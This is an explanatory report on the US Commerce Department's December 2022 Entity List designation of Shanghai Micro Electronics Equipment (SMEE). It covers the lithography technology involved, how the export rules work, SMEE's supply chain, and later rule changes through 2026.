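# The US Entity List designation of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE)

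## SMEE and the US export rules before December 2022

In December 2022 the US Commerce Department added Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main maker of lithography machines, to its Entity List, which names foreign parties to which exports need a special license. Since then, anyone who wants to supply SMEE with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules has had to apply for a license and expect a refusal.

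SMEE could not make an advanced chipmaking machine at the time, but the Chinese state had picked it to learn how.

### What a lithography machine does

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a silicon disk called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and a lens projects a much smaller image of the pattern onto a light-sensitive film on the wafer. A chemical bath dissolves part of the film, leaving the pattern behind, and an etching machine cuts that pattern into the material underneath. *Lithography Technology During the Past Six Decades* (Chen, 2022) reports that this cycle repeats several dozen times per chip. It also notes that across two thousand process steps, a 99 percent success rate at each step would leave practically no working chips. This helps explain why chipmakers are slow to use unproven machines in production.

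A standard formula gives the finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure:

finest pattern = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor k₁ depends on the masks, the lighting and the film, and engineers can lower it only so far, so the large gains come from shorter wavelengths and wider apertures.

The oldest light source still in common use is the i-line, a 365-nanometer line in the spectrum of a mercury lamp. KrF machines use a krypton fluoride laser at 248 nm, and ArF machines an argon fluoride laser at 193 nm. A dry machine projects the light through air, where NA cannot exceed 1. An immersion machine keeps a film of purified water between the last lens and the wafer, which allows a higher NA. According to Chen, the water shortens 193 nm light to the equivalent of 134 nm.

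Nikon, a Japanese company, makes all these types, and its products show roughly what each can print. The i-line and KrF figures below come from Nikon, the immersion figures from Nikon's *Products archive*, and the dry ArF figures from an equipment catalog, Abachy's *Nikon Corporation*.

| Type | Wavelength | NA | Finest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | 365 nm | 0.62 | 280 nm |
| KrF | 248 nm | 0.82 | 110 nm |
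| ArF, dry | 193 nm | 0.92 | 65 nm |
| ArF, immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 38 nm |

Chipmakers name each generation of their processes, or "node", with a number in nanometers, but that number is a looser measure than a machine's resolution. Factories make 28 nm chips on immersion machines that resolve 38 nm. They have used the same kind of machine to make 7 nm chips by exposing a single layer several times with shifted patterns (multipatterning). For finer nodes, they generally use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm.

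AI chips are at the fine end of this range, because smaller transistors give more computation for the same silicon and electricity. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described lithography equipment as the key choke point in China's AI chip supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the world's immersion machines and every commercial EUV machine. Under US pressure the Netherlands blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, and none has gone there since, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Until China could make its own immersion machines, this left its chipmakers dependent on imported ones for their most advanced work, and on the Dutch government's willingness to allow their export.

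### SMEE up to 2022

Shanghai Electric Group, a state-owned industrial company, founded SMEE in 2002. The central government took up lithography the same year under its 863 Program for high technology, and it assigned SMEE to assemble a dry ArF machine from parts that other Chinese firms and institutes would develop. According to the AI Futures Project, the effort fell well short, and the state had to start again in 2008 with a second program, the 02 Special Project.

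SMEE was the integrator in both, designing the machine while others supplied the laser, the lenses and the moving stages that hold the wafer. Platonov and Zheng (2021) report in *Deep Dive*, a profile of the company, that the 02 Special Project required its member firms to give SMEE their most advanced products exclusively. Some of those suppliers also relied on public money to stay in business. U-Precision, which makes the stages, received 321 million yuan in grants in 2019, more than two and a half times its revenue that year.

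The state both sponsored SMEE and held shares in it. TMTPost's *Shanghai Micro Electronics Wins Lithography Machine Contract* (2025) names Shanghai Electric Group and Shanghai Technology Venture Capital among the shareholders, and Bloomberg's *Chinese Chip Gear Leader Achieves Key Breakthrough, Backer Says* (2023) describes Zhangjiang Group as a major state-backed shareholder. SMEE spent several years preparing to sell shares to the public but had not done so by mid-2021.

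SMEE's commercial success came in packaging, the stage at which manufacturers connect and enclose finished chips. Packaging machines print much coarser patterns than front-end machines, which make the circuits. Platonov and Zheng put SMEE's share of the market for packaging lithography at over 80 percent in China and nearly 40 percent worldwide. They give no source, though SMEE has made a similar claim about its global position.

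SMEE's front-end business was far weaker. Its 600 series came in versions for 280, 110 and 90 nm, the first two matching what Nikon's i-line and KrF machines can do. Platonov and Zheng name several large Chinese chipmakers as front-end customers, including SMIC, the country's biggest, but say the revenue came mainly from i-line machines, the simplest kind. According to the AI Futures Project, the KrF model brought in about $50 million in the early 2010s before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest, and the 90 nm ArF model, the SSA600, was prototyped in 2011 but never sold commercially. The same analysis quotes an unnamed Chinese semiconductor executive who told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine in their fabs". One anonymous executive is weak evidence, but the absence of known sales is consistent with the claim.

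The SSA600 is almost certainly a dry machine, although the Tom's Hardware article *China's 28nm-Capable Chip Fabbing Tool on Track Amid Trade War* called it an immersion tool and other accounts have repeated the description. Van Gerven's *Chinese chip gear maker readies 28nm-node immersion scanner* reported that SMEE's website listed a dry ArF scanner for the 90 nm node as the company's most advanced product. *New 0.75 NA ArF scanning lithographic tool* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2011), which presented the prototype, gave its maximum numerical aperture as 0.75. The main reason to use water immersion is to get a numerical aperture above 1, so a 0.75 lens does not need it. SMEE also spent the following decade trying to build what Chinese reports repeatedly called the country's first immersion machine.

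That machine was meant for the 28 nm node, which matters commercially because it is about as far as a chipmaker can go with immersion machines before facing the cost of multipatterning. In June 2020, Zhang (2020), in *First China-made 28nm lithography machine expected to be delivered in 2021-2022*, relayed media reports that SMEE had announced delivery within two years. The date circulating at the time was the fourth quarter of 2021. Platonov and Zheng doubted it because one optics supplier did not expect to finish the factory for the necessary lenses until September 2023. The Chinese laser supplier had also delivered a 40-watt light source firing 4,000 pulses a second, while the comparable ASML machine used 60 watts and 6,000 pulses.

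As the doubters had expected, no machine reached a customer in 2021, and none had publicly appeared by the end of 2022. In 2023, Tech Wire Asia's *China is anticipating its first 28nm lithography machine* reported a new date, the end of that year.

Estimates of how far SMEE trailed ASML depend on the measure. Platonov and Zheng put the gap at "a decade or so". ASML shipped its first commercial ArF machine in 1998, 13 years before SMEE showed its first ArF prototype in 2011. Measured by ArF machines that chipmakers bought and ran, the gap was 24 years in 2022 and still growing. ASML had also been shipping immersion machines since 2004.

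### How the US export rules work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of civilian items and of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The rules cover software and technical know-how as well as physical goods, and they continue to apply after an item leaves the United States. A German firm may need a US license to resell an American component to Shanghai (a "reexport"), and a Chinese firm may need one to pass it to another Chinese firm (an "in-country transfer").

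These restrictions depend on whether an item is "subject to the EAR". US-origin items are, wherever they are in the world. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item is too if controlled US parts, software or technology make up more than a set share of its value. Section 734.4 of the regulations sets that share at 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and at 10 percent for a few embargoed countries such as Iran. For example, a million-dollar machine built by a Japanese company for a Chinese customer would normally fall outside the EAR if it contained $200,000 of controlled US parts, but within them if it contained $300,000. Ordinary American screws and cables do not count toward the total because they are not controlled. For certain sensitive items, any amount of the specified US content is enough.

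The foreign direct product rules can apply even to an item with no American parts. An item can fall under them if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant or major piece of equipment that is itself such a product. There are several of these rules, each with its own list of technologies and limits on destination or buyer. The US government used one in 2020 to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from producing chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

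Most items subject to the EAR need no license for most buyers. BIS keeps a control list of sensitive goods and technologies, and items subject to the EAR but not on that list are classed as EAR99, which exporters can usually ship without a license. Sales to a party on the Entity List can require a license even for these items. BIS's *Entity List* gives the example of an EAR99 item that normally needs no license for a given country. The exporter must still get one if the buyer's entry covers "all items subject to the EAR". Exporters also cannot use license exceptions, which let them ship some controlled goods without applying for a license, unless the entry expressly allows them.

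BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about parties that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programs. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. By early 2022 the list included about 300 Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC, according to Che's *US-China tech war*. SMEE was not yet on the list.

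### The Unverified List, February 2022

BIS's first measure against SMEE was milder than the Entity List designation. On February 7, 2022, BIS announced that it was adding SMEE and 32 other Chinese parties to its Unverified List. The rule, *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), took effect the next day.

The list is for foreign buyers whose legitimacy and reliability BIS has tried and failed to confirm. US officials try to confirm them through end-use checks, which involve visiting the buyer before approving a license or after a shipment to see who is using the goods and for what. BIS said it added all 33 entities because it could not complete a check satisfactorily "for reasons outside the U.S. Government's control". That could mean, for example, that a buyer had vanished from its registered address or failed to produce the goods for inspection, or that its government had refused to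 schedule the visit. BIS did not specify what happened in SMEE's case.

In BIS's press release *Commerce Adds 33 Parties in the People's Republic of China* (2022), Matthew Axelrod, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, said the additions would signal to the Chinese government "the importance of their cooperation in scheduling end-use checks". That suggests that Beijing was the obstacle to checks in at least some of the 33 cases. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Verify Then Trust Commerce Adds 33 Parties in China to Unverified List* raised the related possibility that new Chinese laws against complying with other countries' extraterritorial rules had hindered checks. Neither statement establishes what happened in SMEE's case. BIS also said that a listing did not mean it had specific national security or foreign policy concerns about a party. It explained in the rule that it may use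 the Unverified List when it lacks the information to justify an Entity List entry.

American companies could still sell to SMEE, but under tighter rules. They could no longer use license exceptions, so some shipments that had not needed an individual license now required one, which BIS might not grant. For items that still needed no license, the seller first had to obtain a signed statement from SMEE. According to *US Commerce Department Adds 33 Chinese Entities to Unverified List*, a client note from the law firm Cooley, the statement had to name the end use, end user and destination country. SMEE also had to promise not to divert the goods to a prohibited use, and agree to cooperate with BIS's checks and hand over related documents. Exporters had to file an electronic record of every shipment, whatever its value. A company could get off the list by proving to BIS that it was legitimate,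 which in practice meant allowing the checks.

SMEE also held a ceremony in Shanghai that day to deliver what CGTN's *China delivers its 1st advanced 2.5D/3D chip packaging stepper* (2022) called China's first lithography machine for advanced packaging, a technique for joining several chips closely together in one package. The machine's intended uses included high-end AI chips.

Reaction in China was worried but mostly general. Zhou Mi, a senior researcher at an academy under the Chinese Commerce Ministry, told Che that the additions had "created new shocks to the stability of the supply chain". Chinese trade press focused more on SMEE. JW Insights' *China’s efforts to produce advanced lithography machines have become more difficult* quoted the technology outlet Elecfan, which saw the move as a sign that Washington was now targeting Chinese chip equipment makers. It also relayed the *South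 China Morning Post*'s view that the step was less serious than an Entity List entry but could damage a company trying to catch up. Lucy Chen, of the Taiwanese firm Isaiah Research, thought it was too early to judge the effect on SMEE's production.

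## What the December 2022 listing says: date, grounds and license policy

BIS moved SMEE from the Unverified List to the Entity List ten months after first listing it as unverified. BIS announced the decision on December 15, 2022, and it took effect the next day. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published the rule on December 19. The rule, BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), added 36 organizations, 35 in China and one in Japan. It explains SMEE's addition in only one short paragraph.

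### The committee and the legal standard

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Adding a party takes a majority vote, so three votes are enough. Removing a party or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can block a company's removal unless the dispute goes to a higher body. BIS did not publish how the departments voted on SMEE.

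Section 744.11(b) of the EAR sets the legal standard. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a party has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, is involved in them now, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. That is a much lower bar than proof that a company broke the law. The section gives five examples of such activities:

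- supporting terrorism
- strengthening governments that the State Department has designated as sponsors of terrorism
- supplying or servicing conventional weapons against US interests
- preventing an end-use check
- conduct that risks violating the EAR

None of the five examples in section 744.11(b) mentions China's military modernization, the ground BIS gave for listing SMEE. But the examples are only illustrative, and BIS cited section 744.11(b) as a whole.

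SMEE had no formal chance to respond before the listing took effect. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control rules from that requirement. A listed company can ask to be removed afterward. Under the version of section 744.11 that BIS issued in October 2022, the agency may remove a party that has stopped the activities that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume them. SMEE would have trouble showing that, since BIS has not publicly identified those activities.

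### The stated ground

BIS listed SMEE for "acquiring and attempting to acquire" items of US origin to support the modernization of China's military. The same sentence covers the Shanghai Integrated Circuit Research and Development Center (ICRD). BIS added that this activity was contrary to US national security and foreign policy interests. It did not explain further or name any transaction, item, supplier or military customer.

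The allegation in this sentence is that SMEE had already made or attempted purchases, not that any of them were illegal. Before December 2022, SMEE could lawfully buy many American goods, with extra paperwork once it was on the Unverified List.

BIS was more specific about some other companies in the same rule. It accused Beijing UniStrong, a technology company, of helping to illegally export American electronics to Iran for use in military drones and missiles. It linked another seven organizations to activities that included developing hypersonic weapons and making radomes, the covers that protect a missile's radar. The public record does not show whether BIS had classified evidence about SMEE that it could not publish or whether its evidence was weak.

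BIS's announcement, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), gives the ground as "acquiring or attempting to acquire", so under that wording an unsuccessful attempt would be enough. The rule has "and" instead of "or", and its wording carries more weight because it is the legal text.

In the announcement, officials gave a broader rationale for the whole batch. Thea Rozman Kendler, then assistant secretary for export administration, presented the additions as a follow-up to the October 7, 2022 controls, which restricted China's access to advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment. Alan Estevez, the under secretary who headed BIS, spoke of limiting China's ability to use AI and advanced computing for military modernization and human rights abuses.

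This suggests that SMEE's role in China's effort to build its own lithography machines mattered to the committee. But neither official mentioned SMEE, and the stated ground concerns the company's purchases rather than the machines it was trying to build. By contrast, when BIS listed a group of other Chinese firms in December 2024, it said they were co-developing lithography technology with advanced plants that make chips for military use.

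### The terms of the entry

SMEE's entry gives its full name, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (Group) Co., Ltd., and four aliases: three variants of the English name and the abbreviation SMEE. It lists one address, No. 1525 Zhangdong Road in Shanghai's Pilot Free Trade Zone. The aliases and address help exporters recognize the company when they screen customers.

The license requirement covers "all items subject to the EAR", including ordinary EAR99 goods. It applies whenever SMEE is a party to the transaction, whether as purchaser, intermediary, recipient or end user. A seller therefore cannot avoid it by invoicing a trading company if the goods are going to SMEE. A narrow exemption covers sharing certain less sensitive technology and software while developing technical standards.

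BIS reviews license applications under a presumption of denial, which an applicant can in principle overcome. This is stricter than case-by-case review, in which BIS starts with no fixed view, but less strict than the "policy of denial" it applied to nine Russian organizations it added to the list the same day.

SMEE's entry has no exceptions for less sensitive goods. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, shows that some other Chinese companies' entries provide for case-by-case review by BIS of items needed to detect or treat infectious disease. The entry for SMIC, the chipmaker, provides for case-by-case review of items used in production on 200 mm wafers, an older and smaller size. An American part for one of SMEE's packaging machines faces the same presumption as a part for its planned 28 nm immersion machine.

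The rule let a shipment proceed on the earlier terms only if it was aboard a carrier and en route to a port of export on December 16, under an actual order. This clause covered shipments that had needed no license and shipments made under a license exception. SMEE's suppliers had been unable to use license exceptions since February, so the clause could help only those whose goods had needed no license.

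### How SMEE's listing compares with the others

BIS imposed a license requirement on SMEE for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. It applied the same basic terms to the other main groups of chip companies and research bodies in the rule, but the groups differ in the grounds for listing them and in whether their entries carry a footnote.

| Organizations | Stated ground | Footnote in December 2022 |
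|---|---|---|
| SMEE and ICRD | Acquiring and trying to acquire US items in support of China's military modernization | None |
| 21 organizations, including Cambricon and CETC entities | The same, plus being, or having close ties to, government organizations that support the military and defense industry | Footnote 4 |
| YMTC, its Japanese subsidiary and Hefei Core Storage | Risk of diverting goods to listed parties, including Huawei and Hikvision | None |
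| PXW | Risk of diverting goods to a listed party | None |

Cambricon designs AI chips, YMTC makes memory chips, and PXW is a chip manufacturer in Shenzhen. CETC is a state-owned electronics group with extensive defense business, and Hikvision makes surveillance cameras.

BIS listed YMTC and PXW because, it said, it had information that they could pass American goods on to companies already on the list. For YMTC, it named two of the possible recipients. Its claim about SMEE is stronger, because it alleges actual conduct in support of military modernization, but BIS explained it less.

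For organizations with footnote 4, "items subject to the EAR" also includes certain foreign-made products covered by one of the foreign direct product rules, so the license requirement applies to those products too. For example, a European company might use American equipment to make an electronic component with no American parts. If the component meets the rule's technical conditions, the company needs a license to sell it to Cambricon. SMEE's entry does not create that requirement, although other parts of the EAR may still apply to a sale to SMEE. BIS described the footnote 4 group as major AI chip organizations. SMEE makes chipmaking equipment, which probably explains why its entry lacks the footnote.

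Published counts of the "military modernization" listings differ. BIS counted 30: the 21 in the AI chip group, SMEE, ICRD, and the seven organizations linked to hypersonic weapons and other military work. Reuters reported nine, which matches BIS's count without the AI chip group. The remaining six of the 36 are the four diversion cases in the table, UniStrong, and Tiandy, a surveillance company that BIS linked to human rights abuses in Xinjiang.

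### Why SMEE left the Unverified List

SMEE had been on the Unverified List since February 2022, and its move to the Entity List in December could look like the result of a policy that BIS had introduced two months earlier. On October 7, BIS amended section 744.11 so that it could add a company to the Entity List because a foreign government refused to cooperate with end-use checks. BIS reasoned that if a government keeps blocking these checks, it cannot tell whether goods are being diverted, and that this uncertainty is itself a significant risk. A company can therefore be listed for something outside its control. The change was aimed particularly at companies already on the Unverified List.

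BIS first used this power on December 16, the day SMEE's listing took effect, against the nine Russian organizations rather than SMEE. According to the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022), the Russian government had prevented checks on them for 60 days or more.

The same rule removed SMEE from the Unverified List, along with 25 other Chinese organizations and one in Pakistan, because BIS had now verified them. BIS stated separately that it was adding SMEE to the Entity List for reasons unrelated to the prevention of an end-use check.

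BIS confirmed SMEE's legitimacy and on the same day restricted it for supporting military modernization. The two decisions are less contradictory than they seem because BIS was assessing different things. An end-use check tests whether a buyer is genuine and can account for its goods, not whether its wider work conflicts with US interests. BIS noted in the removal rule that passing a check does not prevent a later Entity List addition.

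In February, it was unclear whether Beijing had been blocking the checks. BIS later credited the removals to cooperation with the Chinese government, and Matthew Axelrod, the enforcement official, said the October policy was "yielding results". This is consistent with Beijing having blocked many of the checks. BIS has not published when it checked SMEE, what it inspected or why the earlier attempt failed.

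BIS removed YMTC from the Unverified List for a different reason. It does not keep a party on both lists at once, and this was the only reason for the removal; BIS did not say that it had verified the company. The difference is easy to miss because the announcement mentions SMEE and YMTC together. It also explains why BIS reported a net total of 25 Chinese parties leaving its restricted lists when the removal rule names 26, the other being SMEE.

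### Changes since 2022

BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 organizations to the list in December 2024, modified 14 existing entries and introduced footnote 5. The new footnote works much like footnote 4 but targets the production of "advanced-node" chips, roughly the most advanced generations of processors and memory. Companies with the footnote face a license requirement for specified foreign-made items, chiefly chipmaking equipment, under a new foreign direct product rule. A special de minimis provision can extend the requirement to other foreign-made items because of their US content.

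BIS gave footnote 5 to seven companies and institutes that were already on the list: ICRD, PXW, the memory chipmaker Fujian Jinhua and four SMIC entities. SMEE did not receive it, and none of the 14 modifications changed its entry. BIS had listed ICRD and SMEE on identical terms in 2022, but foreign suppliers of the specified equipment now face an additional restriction when selling to ICRD.

BIS did not explain why it left SMEE out of the footnote. The footnote is for parties involved in developing or producing advanced-node chips, or at risk of becoming involved, and most of those that received it were chipmakers or research centers. Chinese equipment makers listed in the same rule, such as Naura and SiCarrier, did not receive it either. BIS was therefore most likely targeting the places where advanced chips are made or developed. Disagreement on the committee could also explain the omission,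 because adding a footnote changes an entry, which requires a unanimous vote.

In September 2025, BIS made a broader change, extending Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own. Under its earlier "legally distinct" test, the restrictions covered a listed company's branches in the same country, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries unless BIS listed them by name. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed parties could exploit this test by creating new companies, which BIS then had to find and list individually.

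Under the new affiliates rule, the restrictions automatically covered any foreign company that one or more listed parties owned at least 50 percent of, directly or indirectly. BIS added the listed parties' shares together, so if SMEE and ICRD each owned a quarter of a parts maker, that company would be covered, and BIS would apply the stricter of its owners' license requirements. SMEE's own shareholders did not become restricted by owning it. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers and could be liable for a prohibited sale even if they had not known about the ownership. They also had to investigate if a listed party held a significant minority stake, although such a stake did not trigger the restrictions automatically.

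The affiliates rule was in force for only about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, then prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS gave no reason for the extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked it to the trade truce between the two countries. At the same time, China extended the suspension of its own controls on 16 American organizations by two months to carry out what the two sides had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

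As of early December 2026, the "legally distinct" test still applies. A supplier can sell to a separately incorporated SMEE subsidiary without triggering the restrictions in SMEE's entry if BIS has not listed the subsidiary and SMEE is not a party to the sale. If the goods are really for SMEE, the supplier still needs a license. BIS can also notify suppliers that they need a license for a particular customer if it sees an unacceptable risk that the customer is a front for a listed company.

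## How the listing restricts SMEE's supply of parts

The listing covers only items subject to the EAR, so its effect on SMEE depends on how much of SMEE's machines comes from the United States or contains American technology. SMEE's known suppliers of major subsystems are Chinese. Those suppliers are known to depend in turn on foreign companies, most of them German.

### Who supplied SMEE before the listing

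The main parts of a lithography machine are its light source, the lenses that illuminate the mask and project its pattern, the moving stages that carry the mask and the wafer, the sensors, and the control electronics and software that coordinate the process. Alignment sensors find marks left by earlier layers so that the new pattern lands in the right place, and leveling sensors measure the height of the wafer's surface to keep it in focus.

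SMEE's main supplier of light sources was Beijing RSLaser Opto-Electronics Technology. Platonov and Zheng list two state-owned bodies among its shareholders, one of them the Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They name no foreign company that sold lasers to SMEE or parts to RSLaser. ASML's light sources come from an American company it acquired, Cymer of San Diego, according to *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, an early 2023 article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. There is no sign in either account that Cymer supplied SMEE.

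The stages came from U-Precision, which developed them with Tsinghua University. In 2016 the two introduced a system with two wafer stages, which lets a machine measure one wafer while it exposes another. Platonov and Zheng describe U-Precision as the second company in the world, after ASML, to master the core technology, but they do not say where it bought its own parts.

The optics are much better documented. The China Project's *China's semiconductor industry can't quit German optics* (2023) reported that SMEE's website indicated it generally bought its optical systems from Chinese firms. It traced three of those firms' own purchases through their annual reports and share offering documents.

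| SMEE's supplier | Period | Foreign companies it bought from |
|---|---|---|
| UP Optotech | 2018 to mid-2019 | Newport (US), its largest supplier |
| UP Optotech | 2021 | iC-Haus (Germany), its largest supplier, 11.49% of purchases |
| UP Optotech | 2022 | iC-Haus, its second-largest supplier, 8.5% |
| Focuslight | First half of 2021 | Trumpf, Jenoptik and Rogers Germany (all Germany) and Coherent (US), together over 30% |
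| MLOptic | 2020 and 2021 | Ohara (Japan), a major supplier |
| MLOptic | 2022 | CODIXX and Physik Instrumente (both Germany), together nearly 8% |

The two American companies named are therefore Newport and Coherent. Neither appears as a direct supplier to SMEE, and the filings cover everything the Chinese firms bought for all their customers, so a Newport product could have gone into a lens system for SMEE or into something unrelated. The purchases were also small. UP Optotech spent a little over $13 million on supplies in 2022, which puts its purchases from iC-Haus at about $1.1 million. A small purchase can still matter if nobody else makes the part, but the filings do not show which parts were hard to replace.

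Neither Platonov and Zheng nor The China Project identifies who supplied SMEE's sensors, control electronics or software before the listing. iC-Haus designs specialized chips, so some German electronics may have reached SMEE inside Chinese optical systems.

SMEE now says it has full domestic control of its alignment and leveling sensors, according to the Chinese newspaper 21世纪经济报道 (*重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相*, 2026). It also says that more than 90 percent of the key components in its front-end machines are domestic, according to DIGITIMES (*China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). Three years earlier, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, had told The China Project why such figures call for caution. He said Japan claimed in the 1980s that its satellites were entirely domestic, but it counted only the first tier of manufacturers,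 who bought crucial subcomponents abroad. By that method, a lens system from UP Optotech would count as Chinese even if its components were imported.

### What the listing added to earlier rules

By the time BIS listed SMEE, the company's American suppliers already faced another restriction besides the Unverified List. In October 2022, BIS had introduced broad controls on China's chip industry. BIS later explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that blocking exports of advanced chips would achieve little if China could make the chips itself. The controls therefore covered tools for making chips and items that a supplier knew were for developing or producing such tools in China.

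The table shows what an American company needed in order to sell to SMEE at each stage.

| Period | What the supplier needed |
|---|---|
| Before February 8, 2022 | Usually nothing for EAR99 items. For items on the control list, a license or a license exception where the rules for China required one |
| From February 8, 2022 | A signed statement from SMEE for items that needed no license. No license exceptions |
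| From October 2022 | The same, plus a license for items the supplier knew were for developing or producing chipmaking tools in China |
| From December 16, 2022 | A license for every item subject to the EAR, whatever its use, with a presumption of denial |

The signed statement dropped out at the last stage because BIS took SMEE off the Unverified List.

SMEE makes lithography machines, so a company selling it a precision motor in November 2022 would have had trouble arguing that it did not know what the motor was for. Much of the trade that mattered most to SMEE's front-end program was probably restricted before the listing. The listing covers items regardless of how SMEE would use them, including office computers and factory pumps as well as lens mounts. It also covers parts for all of SMEE's product lines, which, according to Platonov and Zheng, include machines for making LEDs and display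 panels.

The October rule goes further than the listing in one respect, because it restricts items based on what they are for, even if the buyer is not on any list. If an American company sells a lens mount to a Chinese optics firm, which builds it into an assembly for SMEE, the optics firm can normally sell the assembly to SMEE without a US license as long as its US content is within the de minimis share. But the October rule could stop the mount from leaving the United States. Since SMEE's documented American content came through Chinese suppliers, this difference may matter more than the wording of SMEE's entry.

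### Three parts offered to SMEE

Suppose SMEE wants to buy three parts for a packaging machine.

To sell SMEE an ordinary $500 cooling valve made in Ohio and classed as EAR99, the manufacturer needs a license and should expect a refusal. A distributor in Shanghai that already has the valve in stock also needs a license, because the rules cover transfers within China.

The Dutch sensor assembly that SMEE wants costs $100,000 and contains $20,000 of controlled American electronics. This 20 percent share is below the 25 percent de minimis threshold, so the Dutch company does not need a US license. If the share were above the threshold, the company would have to either redesign the assembly with fewer American parts or apply for a license and expect a refusal.

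The last part is a block of Japanese optical glass with no American content, so the de minimis rule does not apply. The glassmaker may have used American equipment, but SMEE's entry has no footnote that would require a license on that basis. The sale therefore needs no US license unless the glass falls under one of the other foreign direct product rules for sensitive items.

The December 2024 rules do not change these answers. They introduced footnote 5, which SMEE did not receive, and a separate foreign direct product rule for specified advanced chipmaking equipment going to any buyer in China. The valve, sensor assembly and glass in this example are ordinary parts for a packaging machine, not specified equipment.

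A part for an advanced front-end machine could be treated differently. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) explained that a specified foreign-made item can fall under the 2024 controls if it contains any US content, or even a single chip made with American tools. Almost all modern equipment contains such a chip, but the controls exempt items from 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. Those two countries have their own controls on certain advanced tools and on components specially designed for those tools, so a Dutch or Japanese company might still need a license from its own government.

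### The listings of suppliers and other lithography developers

BIS has since listed several organizations connected to SMEE or to lithography. These listings can affect SMEE indirectly by making it harder for its Chinese partners to buy American parts.

In December 2024, BIS said that some of that month's additions to the Entity List were meant to impair the companies' ability to produce chipmaking equipment, a purpose it had not stated for SMEE two years earlier. One of the companies was Shanghai Yuliangsheng Technology. BIS placed it and the toolmaker SiCarrier in a group of ten that it said could contribute to Huawei's efforts to help China make advanced chips domestically, in support of military modernization. Yuliangsheng's license terms match SMEE's, and its entry has no footnote 5.

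Yuliangsheng has received technical help and staff from SMEE, according to unnamed sources in Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* Two people told the outlet that Yuliangsheng, Huawei and SiCarrier were working together on an immersion machine. By September 2025, SMIC was testing one made by Yuliangsheng, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Stratfor's *China* (2025). If these accounts are right, some of SMEE's expertise has moved into a second lithography program, which faces the same US restrictions on parts. BIS did not mention SMEE in its explanation, so there is no official evidence that the connection played a role.

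Dongfang Jingyuan, a Beijing company, was the main company in the group that BIS accused of developing lithography technology with advanced chip plants. In early 2022, ASML was pursuing a complaint that Dongfang Jingyuan had infringed its trade secrets, JW Insights reported. No supply relationship between Dongfang Jingyuan and SMEE appears in either source.

The Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the RSLaser shareholder, was also added that month, though this drew less attention. It did receive footnote 5. Under the ownership test now in force, the institute's listing does not restrict RSLaser, but it makes buying equipment for any research the two might share harder for the institute.

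BIS added the two optics institutes, the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics and the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, to the Entity List on January 6, 2025, in *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025). It said they were "acquiring and attempting to acquire" US items in support of military modernization, the same phrase it had used for SMEE. It added that the group of seven organizations that included them had ties to activities such as hypersonic weapons development and modeling weapons damage. The rule does not mention lithography.

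Other sources link the two institutes to SMEE. Platonov and Zheng report that the Shanghai institute supplied SMEE with gratings, which are optical components with fine parallel lines that split light. An American company now needs a license to sell the institute even an ordinary component for its gratings. The Changchun institute backed the founding of UP Optotech in 2001, according to The China Project, but UP Optotech is a separate company, so the Changchun listing does not automatically apply to it.

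In July 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks criticized the Commerce Department for adding no Chinese companies to an export control list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to TaiwanPlus' *US Lawmakers Press Trump Administration on AI Chip Exports to China*.

### What is known about actual supply

These rules restrict what companies may sell to SMEE without a license, but there is limited evidence on whether SMEE actually received fewer parts.

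Press coverage at the time of the listing did not settle how it would affect SMEE's supply of parts. In *US adds 36 Chinese entities into Entity List, including YMTC*, Lin predicted specific problems for the AI chip designer Cambricon, such as losing updates to its design software, but made no comparable prediction about SMEE's parts. Lin also quoted unnamed sources who told DIGITIMES that SMEE was involved in modernizing China's military, which repeats the US government's reason for the listing but adds little support for it.

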